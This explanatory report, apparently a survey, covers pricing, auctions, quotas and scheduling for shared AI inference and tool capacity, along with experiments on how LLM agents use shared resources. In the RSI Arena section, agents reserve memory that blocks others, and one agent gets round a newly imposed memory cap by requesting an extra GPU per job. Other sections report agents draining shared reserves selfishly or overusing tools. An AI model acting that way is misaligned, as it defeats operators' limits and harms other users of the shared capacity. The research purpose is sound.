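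The usual remedy is a toll equal to the harm. *Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue* (2023) describes it as making each customer who joins pay the expected loss they cause others. The right toll equals the harm at the level of use that remains once agents are paying it. In this example, it is about 6.8 cents. Arrivals then fall from 8 to 6.8 a minute, and the total net gain rises from 40 to about 47 cents a minute, counting the toll as a transfer. A toll of 20 cents, the harm at 8 arrivals a minute, would drive every agent away because a request is worth only 10 cents. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show how to find such tolls for several groups of users by solving a system of equations, if the operator knows how each group's demand responds to its total cost.

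Letting agents see the queue restores the dominant strategy if the server takes requests in order of arrival. An agent then knows how many requests are ahead of it, and later arrivals cannot delay it. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) showed that the operator still needs a toll in this setting. In the example, each request takes 6 seconds on average, so each place in the queue costs an agent 1 cent of delay. Without a toll, an agent joins whenever fewer than 10 requests are in the system, and the combined net gain for everyone is 48 cents a minute. The gain is highest, at 55 cents a minute, when agents join only if there are fewer than 4. Any toll above 5 cents and up to 6 produces that limit.

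An agent's own rule for joining doesn't involve the arrival rate, because the agent can see all that matters to it. The best limit does depend on the arrival rate, because joining a queue does more harm when many others are about to arrive. By Naor's formulas, the toll for the same server varies widely:

| Arrivals per minute | Best limit on requests in the system | Toll per request |
|---|---|---|
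| 1 | 9 | up to 1 cent |
| 5 | 5 | above 4, up to 5 cents |
| 8 | 4 | above 5, up to 6 cents |
| 20 | 2 | above 7, up to 8 cents |

So the operator needs a forecast of demand. Honest choice remains dominant in a visible queue even if the forecast is wrong, but a wrong forecast leads to too many requests or too few. *Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022) describes later models that drop Naor's assumption of a known arrival rate.

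An operator that keeps the toll revenue may also prefer a toll higher than the one that is best for everyone. At 8 arrivals a minute, revenue is greatest at a toll of 8 cents, which limits the system to two requests. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that the revenue-maximizing toll is also the best for everyone if all customers value their time equally and the operator can charge a simple two-part tariff. If customers value their time differently, the revenue-maximizing toll can be higher than the best toll for everyone, lower than it or equal to it.

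Researchers have begun to apply these tolls to language models. He et al. point out that a flat price per token can't reflect the delay a request causes, because two requests with the same number of tokens can cause different delays depending on when they arrive and what the server has cached. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) adds a congestion price to each model's query fee for the delay that additional traffic causes, including delay to other jobs. Once these prices are fixed, the cheapest plan for querying the models can be chosen separately for each type of job.

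When a visible queue serves requests strictly in order of arrival, one long job can hold up many short ones. If the operator lets urgent requests jump ahead, later arrivals can again delay an agent. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices for different priorities that maximize the system's net value and give agents an incentive to choose their priority honestly, but its formulas require each group's delay cost, service time and demand.

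### Splitting requests among identities

One principal can run many agents or open many accounts, so an operator must check whether splitting a request among them lowers the bill. It doesn't at a flat price per search, since five searches at 2 cents each cost 10 cents whether one account makes them or five do.

If the price rises with each account's own purchases, an agent can save money by splitting its purchases across several accounts. Suppose an account's first search costs 1 cent, its second 2 and its third 4. With one account, the searching agent buys two searches and nets 13 cents. With three accounts, it buys three searches at 1 cent each and nets 16. Anyone with enough accounts therefore faces a flat price of 1 cent. Per-account caps and free allowances fail in the same way. A volume discount instead encourages separate principals to buy through one account.

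If the price rises with total sales from a shared pool, the number of accounts makes no difference, because each search has the same effect on the price whoever buys it. The size of an order can matter, though. In the pool of 1,000 searches, for example, the price stays at 1 cent until agents have used 265 and then doubles with every further 184. If the operator charges a whole order at the price in force when it arrives, an agent that orders 184 searches just after the first 265 are used pays $1.84. Buying them one at a time would cost about $2.65, so large orders get an unintended discount. The operator can remove the discount by pricing each search in an order as if it were bought separately. The total is then the same however the agent divides the order, as long as nobody else buys in between.

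Extra accounts also undermine the repair for repeat visits. If the operator sets each account's price based on the use of all the others, a principal with two accounts can use less on one to lower the price on the other. The repair therefore works only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same principal, which a flat price that never changes does not require.

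## How do posted prices compare with auctions, quotas and priority tiers?

Two posted prices, one for ordinary service and a higher one for fast service, can capture most of the benefit of serving urgent requests first, but the operator has to know roughly how much speed is worth to its agents. An auction works without that knowledge, but agents learn what they owe only after everyone has bid. Quotas protect each agent's share but sometimes give capacity to less valuable work. Direct comparisons are scarce. In a 2026 simulation that compared posted prices with a market, which one performed better depended on how busy the system was.

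### What providers charge for speed

The large model providers sell through static posted prices, usually with a few versions of the same model that differ in how soon the customer gets an answer. These are prices that Anthropic and OpenAI listed in fall 2026, in dollars per million input and output tokens:

| Model | Customer can wait | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 |
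| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 |

OpenAI's price list has four named tiers, but two of them, Batch and Flex, cost the same for GPT-6 Astra. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI discounts the standard rate by 30 percent for background requests that can take up to two hours and by 40 percent for those that can take up to eight.

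A job that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 25 cents, 50 cents or $1, depending on the tier. The agent should pay the extra 50 cents for the fast tier if the added speed is worth more than that to its principal. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, customers can choose the tier for each request, so an agent could pay for speed only on the steps that someone is waiting for.

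These fast tiers mainly offer quicker text generation, up to 2.5 times the usual speed in Anthropic's case. Priority in the queue is a separate product and is harder to buy. Mistral's *Priority Tier* puts a customer's requests ahead of standard traffic when load is high, but only for organizations with a special entitlement and up to a custom rate limit. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a similar tier, which Anthropic no longer sells, for customers that committed to a number of tokens per minute for one month to a year.

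### Why sellers like flat rates

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, find that the best plan for a provider is a committed-spend contract. The buyer pays for a budget and then divides it among classes of tokens, each priced at marginal cost. The token rates guide how the buyer uses the budget, but they only cover marginal cost, so the provider has to earn its profit on the contract. An agent that draws on such a budget is in much the same position as one under a spending cap.

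*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) also accounts for the buyer's urgency. In its model, a single seller offers fast, expensive hardware and slower, cheaper hardware. Each buyer privately knows how much it would pay, how many tasks it has and how much it cares about speed. Suppose fast hardware adds 12 cents of value to an urgent task and 3 cents to a less urgent one. With any surcharge between 3 and 12 cents, buyers choose the fast tier for urgent tasks and the slow tier for less urgent ones, without having to declare how urgent a task is.

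This sorting requires urgent buyers to gain more from the upgrade than other buyers do. McDougall and Sankaralingam expect this because urgent buyers value each saved second more and prefer small batches, where fast hardware has its largest advantage. For example, the faster hardware might be 1.5 times as fast on a single request but only 1.2 times as fast on a batch of 64. When they calibrated the model to two generations of Nvidia processors, the condition held in 83 percent of 105 configurations.

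Once the tiers have sorted buyers by urgency, the best price per task doesn't depend on how many tasks a buyer has. Serving a hundred tasks at a given quality costs the seller exactly a hundred times as much as serving one, so the seller has no cost saving to pass on as a volume discount. This supports the flat rates that providers charge. (Any rate per token, flat or not, also rewards a seller that inflates the count.)

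The best price list for a seller can waste capacity. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's model, the seller turns away every buyer whose willingness to pay falls below a threshold, because serving them would mean charging the others less. If willingness to pay follows an exponential distribution, the threshold equals the average under their formula, which excludes about 63 percent of buyers. An operator that wants the most value from a shared deployment would serve many of those excluded buyers. The model leaves out queues, so it has little bearing on what to charge during a rush.

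### Bidding for a place in the queue

A fast tier gives the same priority to a request that gains slightly more than the surcharge and one that gains fifty times as much. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which users bid for priority instead. Each bid gives the value of moving a request from the back of the queue to the front, and the paper assumes that moving halfway up is worth half as much.

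Serving the highest bids first would slow everyone down, because it would make language model servers repeat work. When several requests begin with the same long document, the server processes the document once and caches the result. If unrelated requests come in between, the server may drop the result and have to compute it again. Harris and colleagues therefore keep requests with the same opening text together and use bids only to order the groups and the requests within each group. The group with the highest average bid goes first.

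Suppose requests A and B share a document and C is unrelated. Going from last to first is worth 8 cents to A, 2 cents to B and 6 cents to C.

| Order | Total value | Keeps A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 cents | No |
| C, A, B | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 cents | Yes |
| A, B, C | 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 cents | Yes |

The auction chooses C, A, B, because C's bid of 6 is higher than the average of 5 for A and B. Each user then pays for the harm its bid does to the others, on the same principle as a queue toll:

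- **C pays 5 cents.** If it had bid nothing, A and B would have gone first and gained 9 cents instead of 4.
- **A pays 1 cent,** which is what B loses by going after A instead of before it.
- **B pays nothing,** because its bid changes nobody's place.

A nets 3 cents. Bidding 11 cents would move its group to the front, but A would then owe 6 cents for a place worth 8 and net 2. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy within each batch of requests, as it is in a second-price auction.

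Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one processor with 1,024 waiting requests, invented values and honest bids. The auction raised the total value by 12 to 18.6 percent over an order that kept the groups together but ignored the bids, with practically no change in waiting time. Sorting only by bid produced more value, but in one workload the average wait for the first word of an answer was 12 times as long. With a mixed workload, the auction's gain fell from 12 percent when it could order all 1,024 requests at once to 1 percent when it ordered them in batches of 32.

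When one group of requests had all the value, the auction roughly doubled the total because it put that group first. An order that ignores bids puts such a group in the middle of the queue on average.

### How much of this could two posted tiers achieve?

Harris and colleagues compared their auction with an order that ignores bids, not with posted tiers. A well-priced priority tier would already provide part of the gain, so the auction's advantage over it would be smaller.

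A rough estimate of the fast tier's benefit assumes that requests share no text and that each tier serves its requests in random order. A standard request then waits behind all the fast requests and half of the other standard ones, while a fast request waits behind only half of the other fast ones. Paying the surcharge therefore moves a request up by half the queue on average, however many others pay. Honest choice is again a dominant strategy, and an agent should pay if half the value of going from last to first exceeds the surcharge.

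Suppose these values are spread evenly between 0 and 20 cents, and the surcharge is 5 cents. Requests worth more than 10 cents then go first. This ordering achieves three-quarters of the gain over a random order that sorting every request by value would achieve. Three equal-sized tiers would achieve eight-ninths, but an agent choosing among three does need to guess how many others will choose each.

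In Harris and colleagues' tests, a few requests were worth far more than the rest. With that distribution of values, two tiers achieve 77 percent of the possible gain if agents pay the surcharge on about 19 percent of requests, but only 59 percent if they pay it on half. So the auction's main advantage is that nobody has to guess the right surcharge. An operator that has good logs, or adjusts the surcharge as it learns, gives up much less by posting prices.

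The auction also requires more trust in the operator than posted tiers do, because C can't check its 5-cent charge without seeing the other bids. A first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid, removes that problem but rewards agents for bidding less than their true value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies such auctions in a different market, where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Even with strategic bidding, that market achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible value. The guarantee rises to 82 percent if the second-highest value is always at least half of the average highest value.

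### An automatic bidder with a budget

Bidding honestly in every batch can use up a budget by mid-morning. Harris and colleagues therefore designed a program that bids for the user and works as follows:

1. It divides the budget by the number of batches to get a target spend per batch.
2. It bids each request's value divided by 1 + μ, where μ starts at zero.
3. After each batch, it raises μ in proportion to any overspending, or lowers it if spending fell short, but never below zero.

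With $10 for 100 batches, the target is 10 cents per batch. If the first batch costs 30 cents and μ rises by 0.02 for each cent over the target, μ becomes 0.4 and the next bids are 71 percent of the true values. This μ is an estimate of *k* in the earlier rule for an agent under a budget cap, value ≥ (1 + *k*) × price. Adjusting μ after each batch replaces the forecast used to set *k*, and the same method would work for an agent that buys from a price list.

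Harris and colleagues prove that the program's average loss per batch, compared with the best bids in hindsight, shrinks toward zero as the number of batches grows. The proof assumes that conditions in each batch come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a predictable afternoon rush. Total value can also fall when everyone uses the program, because a user short of money may bid 5 cents for a request worth 10, and that request may lose its place to one worth 6. In a simulation of 60 batches, total value was about 10 percent lower than with honest bids.

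### A market against posted prices

*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) directly compares posted prices with a market. The simulated agents need AI services that depend on shared machines, some nearby and some in distant data centers. Each task loses value with delay and is worth nothing after its deadline. In every round of the market, agents report what their tasks are worth, which posted prices don't require. The market then searches for the most valuable set of tasks that fits the available capacity, and each agent pays for the harm it does to others, as in the inference auction.

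The market did better than the posted prices at medium load. At high load, it did worse in four of six settings than a posted price that responded to demand.

The market's failure to account for congestion may explain this reversal. It allocates each round as if the speed of each service were fixed, but the tasks it admits slow the services down, and the simulation deducts the lost value. A price that rises with demand discourages some of those tasks. If this explanation is right, the result counts against markets that ignore congestion, and a market that charged for delay might have done better.

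The market's honesty guarantee also depends on how the services share machines. It holds if, for any two machines, either they have no services in common or one supports every service the other does. It can fail if, say, one machine supports search and translation while another supports translation and summarization. With one such overlap, the market missed the best allocation in 14.7 percent of high-load rounds, and agents could then gain by misreporting. These overlaps don't affect a posted price's honesty guarantee, though they may make a good price harder to find.

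Lovén and colleagues ran a simulation on recorded agent workloads, not a live deployment, and used a formula to set the loss from each delay. Their simulation therefore can't show whether real AI agents would report values sensibly to a market or respond sensibly to a price. Posted prices did better in some settings and worse in others, so the results give an operator no general reason to prefer either method.

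### Quotas

A quota gives each agent a fixed amount of capacity. Suppose two agents share a pool of four searches, one with a routine task and the other with an urgent one. Successive searches are worth 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0.5 cents to the routine task and five times as much to the urgent task. A quota of two searches each yields a total value of 96 cents. At a price of 8 cents per search, the agent with the urgent task buys three searches and the other agent buys one, which raises the total value to 105 cents.

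But if the operator mistakenly charges 2 cents, the two agents want eight searches. If the routine agent arrives first, it takes three of the four available searches, and the total falls to 69 cents. A price set too low can overload a system, while a quota keeps total use within capacity even when it divides that capacity badly.

This is a good reason to use both, as providers do. Anthropic bases each organization's rate limit on its history and account standing. OpenAI may move a customer's traffic from the fast tier to the standard one if that traffic grows too quickly.

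### Sharing without money

When a department's agent pays its own company's server team, the company as a whole neither gains nor loses money. The payment affects behavior only if someone holds the department or its agent to a budget. Many universities and companies would rather not charge their own teams, but asking each team to rate the priority of its jobs from 1 to 10 gives every team a reason to answer 10.

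*Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to discourage such exaggeration. In its model, *n* teams share a server that runs one job per round. Each team receives a new job every round, and waiting jobs sometimes expire.

1. Each team reports how many top jobs it has waiting. A top job is one in the best 1/*n* of the jobs that team usually gets.
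2. The operator picks at random among the teams that reported at least one, and the chosen team runs its best job.
3. The operator estimates how each team's report changed every other team's prospects, compared with a typical honest report, and records the result in a virtual account for each pair of teams.
4. A team that has cost any other team too much must report zero for a while.

An honest team's entries average out to zero, so it rarely has to sit out, while a team that always claims to have top jobs soon has to. Over a long period, each honest team can secure a fixed share of the value it would get by running its best 1/*n* of jobs without waiting, even if all the other teams collude against it.

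That guaranteed share depends on how long jobs can wait. With four teams, each team has a top job in a quarter of the rounds, so one arrives per round on average, but in 32 percent of rounds no team has one. If jobs expire unless they run immediately, the server runs top jobs in only 68 percent of rounds, and each team is guaranteed 68 percent of its ideal. If jobs can wait, the server works through the backlog in rounds when no new top job arrives, and the guaranteed share approaches 100 percent.

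The scheme treats all teams equally, so a team whose work is five times as valuable as everyone else's gets no extra time, whereas a price would let it buy more. A team could also gain by registering as two. Lin and colleagues mention that Google instead uses an internal marketplace with dynamic prices for its shared training resources.

### Which method suits which deployment

Static prices with two or three speed tiers suit an operator whose demand is similar from day to day and whose agents need to know the bill in advance. If load varies widely, the operator should raise the price when load is high.

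Auctions make the most sense for large providers, which have hundreds of requests waiting at once and know little about what each is worth. A company with a few dozen agents would probably gain too little from better ordering to justify running an auction. It could start with a posted price and a quota as a backstop, and add a fast tier if urgent work is delayed. If its teams have equal claims on the machines and no budgets of their own, virtual accounts suit it better than prices, especially when most jobs can wait.

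## Do groups of AI agents overuse shared resources when use is free?

Groups of AI agents often overuse a free shared resource, but selfishness is only part of the reason. In several experiments from 2026, agents crowded onto one option while a better one went almost unused, and in one of these experiments they ignored capacity that had come back into service. A price can correct the overuse that comes from selfishness, but it does much less to correct the rest and could leave even more capacity idle.

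Overuse is selfish when an agent gains from using an extra unit and others are harmed. Coordination fails when the agents' choices combine badly and nobody gains from it, as when 47 drivers sit in traffic on one road while three have another to themselves. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether a single agent could have done better by changing only its own choice. If so, the problem is coordination, and the agents were already failing to act on an incentive, so they might not act on a charge either.

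### Draining a resource that regrows

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, set up a game in which overuse is plainly selfish. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for harvesting a shared stock, half with instructions to be selfish and half with instructions to serve the group. Groups of 4 to 256 strategies then played for 20 rounds. When the stock is full, an agent gets 2 units in a round if it shows restraint and 4 if it doesn't, whatever the others do. Each agent ends up with 42 units if everyone takes 2 units a round until the last and then takes 4, but with only 4 units if everyone takes 4 in the first round, because the stock never recovers.

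The researchers also simulated 512 users who copied whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish strategies, and total returns were low. Harvesting was free. A charge on the extra units would have cut the selfish strategies' earnings and given users less reason to copy them. This could work even if the strategies ignored the charge, as long as the users looked at their bills.

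Agents can also drain a resource without instructions to be selfish. In GovSim, an earlier benchmark described by Reid and colleagues, language models with neutral instructions usually depleted simulated fisheries and pastures quickly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rational self-interest would lead to the same result. In each of 180 runs, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed households that shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running. Drawing on the reserve was free, and the agents could not communicate, but their prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce later capacity.

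The households needed a combined 11 kWh per round from the reserve, which held up to 60 kWh and regrew fastest when half full. When it could regrow at least 11 kWh per round, the agents kept it healthy. When it could regrow at most 9.2 kWh, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort. They could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. The agents mostly hurt themselves, because they had to take over 90 percent of the resulting grid energy in the second half of the run.

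Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with a calculation for agents that care only about their own electricity service. Such agents preserve the reserve if they value service in the next round at 95 percent of service now, but at 90 percent they drain it about as badly as the language models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, though the experiment can't show whether the cause was poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46 to 10 percent.

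A charge could help here even if the agents plan badly, because they would pay now for use that contributes to a shortage later. The charge should rise only when the reserve is running low. In the runs with fast regrowth, a charge would have led agents to give up electricity for no benefit.

### Requesting a place that may be taken

In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. An agent scores a point if it requests a unit and there is enough for every agent that asked, or if it makes no request and the others overload the resource. Otherwise it loses a point. The experiment had 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

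With four agents and two units of the resource, a group of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by coin flip would have done so in 31.25 percent. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts. In groups of three agents with one unit, changing only the personality raised the overload rate from 25 percent for cautious agents to 89 percent for optimists.

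Coin flips are a demanding benchmark, because the scoring rule rewards selfish agents for requesting more often than that. A request succeeds if at most one of the other three agents makes one, while holding back scores only if all three do. If every agent requests with probability *p*, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³,

which gives a *p* of about 0.65 and an overload in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models were close to this figure, perhaps by coincidence, and the larger ones were well above it. A fee worth 0.75 points per request would make a probability of one half the selfish equilibrium, and overload would fall to 31.25 percent. A fee could therefore correct a large part of the problem among agents that calculate well. It is harder to predict what it would do to agents that request more than self-interest recommends.

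*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used the same scoring with seven agents and a capacity of one to six. The agents used six very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, to predict the next round's demand from recent counts. A separate program turned each prediction into a probability of making a request. In the simplest population, agents made requests at random, with a probability set to match capacity. More sophisticated populations combined different models, learned from their scores and, in one version, formed groups.

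The coin flippers did better than the sophisticated populations when capacity was less than about half the number of agents, and worse when it was more. With two units for seven agents, the coin flippers overloaded the resource least, while with five units the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. "Sophisticated" here means diverse and able to learn, and the experiment doesn't compare weak models with strong ones. The ratio of capacity to agents can help an operator judge where a charge would be useful. When there is room for most agents, a charge can prevent little overload and may only discourage useful requests.

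Neither game charged for access. Johnson says each attempt uses a device's battery power, but the score doesn't count this. The games are also a poor model of metered tools because the score rewards agents for staying away, whereas an agent that stays away from a search tool gets no search results. With one unit for seven agents, the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet one set of agents won 84.2 percent of the time, mostly by staying away.

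### Fifty agents and two roads

The clearest failure of coordination comes from a traffic game in which 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*). A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. The researchers varied only the daily message to all the agents and ran each version ten times.

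| Daily message | Typical average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Many switched, with uneven splits |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed fairly balanced |
| The same, plus a warning that others might go there | 95 minutes | About 96 percent crowded onto one road |

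With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95 minutes but could arrive in 26 by switching if no one else did. Few agents switched, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds. In explaining their choices, agents often said that other drivers would switch. Claude Haiku and Gemini also shifted away from the recommended road after the warning, but did not settle on one road. Groups of 20 people who got the same warning stayed close to an even split.

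A standard congestion toll would change nothing in this game. The even split is best for everyone and is also where selfish drivers would end up, so the right toll is the same on both roads. A higher toll on the crowded road would give agents another reason to switch, but they already pass up a 69-minute saving. If the toll were high enough to move one agent, it might move nearly all of them, since they are copies of the same model. Something similar happened when the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times. In the next round, 86 to 98 percent of agents changed roads, which moved the traffic jam to the other road.

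### Capacity that agents leave unused

Groups of AI agents can also underuse free resources. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 16 agents each have one job to finish before a deadline and can send it to either of two servers. Server A fails and then recovers, after which it can take six jobs a round, while server B can always take two. The status report is two rounds out of date, so it still lists server A as down after the server has recovered.

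In one test, the researchers had all the agents use B at first and then let the remaining 12 choose freely. Without an explanation that A might recover, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions. A 69-word explanation, together with a more detailed report, raised the share choosing A to 58 percent for Luna and 99 percent for Haiku.

Charging agents to use A would make this underuse worse, because they already think requests to it are futile. A discount for trying A makes more sense, because the first agent to succeed gives the others useful information, much as an agent that loads a better model onto a shared GPU helps those that use it later. Correcting the status report would be simpler than offering a discount.

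A different problem arose when agents saw a record of one success at A. With nine jobs left and one round to go, the two servers could finish eight, but four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to A. About six jobs finished, and B was idle. An agent that went to A with all the others had a two-thirds chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed alone at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored B, the smaller server, too heavily and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

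A congestion charge would correct only a small part of this loss. If selfish agents knew the capacities and the number of jobs left, each would choose A with a probability of 81 percent, and they would finish 7.29 jobs on average. If they all used the best common probability, 74 percent, they would finish 7.40. A surcharge on A of about 15 percent of a job's value would bring selfish agents to that probability and gain 0.11 jobs. The models that all chose A finished 1.4 fewer jobs than the 7.40 average.

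Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, helped two models much more:

| Jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
| Same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.00 |

All agents see the same posted price, so copies of one model may all react to it in the same way. When agents shared a random number, 7 of 24 Sol groups sent most of their jobs to the small server and finished only two to four jobs. Separate random charges for each agent, like the random parking fees that Cohen and colleagues proposed, might spread requests better, but none of these experiments tried them.

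### Closer to a metered deployment

In most of these games, the agents all choose at the same time, make requests of the same size and value success equally. But an operator with metered tools has jobs that vary widely in value and length, and the agents may not know who else is using the pool.

*Worse Together* includes a more realistic simulation of a shared token budget. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens overnight, but the budget is 100 million. One researcher has 40 tests for an executive review (72 million tokens), another has ten experiments for a paper (54 million), a third has 40 routine checks (72 million), and the fourth has a software build that could wait until Friday (90 million). All the jobs start automatically. If too many run at once, the system discards unfinished output and bills for producing it again.

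Across the 25 scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for a single agent that handled everyone's jobs. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Much of the shortfall came from agents doing nothing. Only 10 percent of the Sonnet 5 agents ever acted in teams of 16, compared with 66 percent in teams of four. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value improved the results at every team size.

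A price per token could do some of that ranking. If the price were high enough that only the 40 tests and the first five experiments were worth running, the total would be 99 million tokens. But a price can't influence an agent that never looks at its jobs, so the operator would also have to change the default so that a job starts only after its agent accepts the charge. *Worse Together* had a shared budget but didn't charge individual agents, so it didn't test this.

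Only one of these experiments charged each agent for what it used, and it ran on real machines. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, six days to train a language model on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs. Each agent had a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for calls to its own model, and the platform deducted its use from both. The agents used 6,905 of their 10,000 GPU-hours. No comparison group had free GPU time, so the experiment can't show how much the charge reduced use. Jobs still had to queue despite the charge, and one that needed eight GPUs waited almost 31 hours.

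The agents could reserve the machines' ordinary memory without using up any budget, and their reservations interfered with each other's work. One agent ran four jobs that each used one GPU and reserved 120 GB of memory, which left four other GPUs on the same machine idle and blocked another agent's job. Within 24 hours, eight of the ten agents requested more than 64 GB per GPU for a total of 427 jobs. Some of those jobs may have needed the memory, but the agents had no budgetary reason to reserve less.

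The researchers responded by capping memory at 64 GB per GPU, so a job that used more had to reserve another GPU. One minute later, an agent running on Grok 4.7, whose evaluation jobs had each reserved one GPU and 80 GB, began requesting two GPUs and 120 GB for each job. A direct charge for memory could have avoided tying up the second GPU. For example, the platform could bill each job for the number of GPUs it reserves or for its memory divided by 64 GB, whichever is greater. It would then have billed the original job for 1.25 GPUs and left the second GPU available for other jobs.

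## Do AI agents use less when they are shown a price or a budget?

AI agents often use less when they can see prices and their own spending, but not reliably enough for a posted price to limit use on its own. In one 2026 experiment, agents given this information spent less than half as much on average, but one model went over budget on a third of its tasks. In other experiments, agents hardly reacted, or spent more simply because they had a larger budget. Operators can get steadier results by training agents with a penalty for each call, or by using separate software that blocks calls.

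Most of these experiments test whether an agent stays under a cap, which is different from weighing a price. At 2 cents a search, the agent in the five-search example should stop after three, even if it has $10 to spend. With a cap of ten searches and no price, it has no reason to stop before the fifth. An agent could stay under every cap and still ignore prices, so an experiment that changes only the budget can't show how it would respond to a posted price.

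### Overuse before anyone mentions money

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven models decide when to use a tool. The tools were a web search and a calculator, with three tasks for each. Every model answered each question without the tool, with the tool required, and with a free choice. Comparing the first two answers shows in hindsight which calls helped. In one task, the models described 500 people, products and other entities taken from real chat logs, and an automated judge scored the share of correct claims. The table gives results for four of the models, with the share of questions they searched on in brackets.

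| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on nearly a third of the questions and did no better than if it had never searched. It chose the wrong questions to search on, but didn't search too often. On a set of short factual questions, it also searched too often. It scored 0.66 with searches on 49 percent of them, while the best choice in hindsight for each question would have scored 0.76 with searches on 11 percent. The hindsight scores are somewhat inflated because they take the better of two answers to every question, and some of the difference between the answers is luck.

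A needless search can also make the answer worse. When asked about "Sky Blue," GPT-OSS-120B described the color and got a perfect score. After a search that returned mostly football clubs, it wrote about Coventry City and scored 0.58. Searching lowered the score for 32 percent of the entities that this model described well without searching.

These mistakes limit how much a price can help. A charge of 2 cents helps if the agent drops its least useful searches first, but an agent that can't tell which searches are useful will drop good and bad ones alike.

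Longer tasks contain more waste. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research tasks. In these runs, 68 percent of the tool calls could be deleted or merged with a neighboring call without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. This measure also uses hindsight, and a search that found nothing may still have been worth trying. But some of the waste came from agents repeating nearly the same call and getting nearly the same result. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models and found that agents also keep spending on tasks that are unlikely to succeed.

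Some of this overuse comes from a built-in preference for calling tools. Another paper titled *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six small open models and located internal features that predict whether a model will make a call or ask the user for missing information. When the two groups of features were equally active, the models still leaned toward a call. In five of the six models, canceling this bias by shifting the model's internal activity raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points and hardly lowered it on requests that did need one. The study did not test prices, but a price shown to such a model would have to overcome this bias.

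### Raising the price

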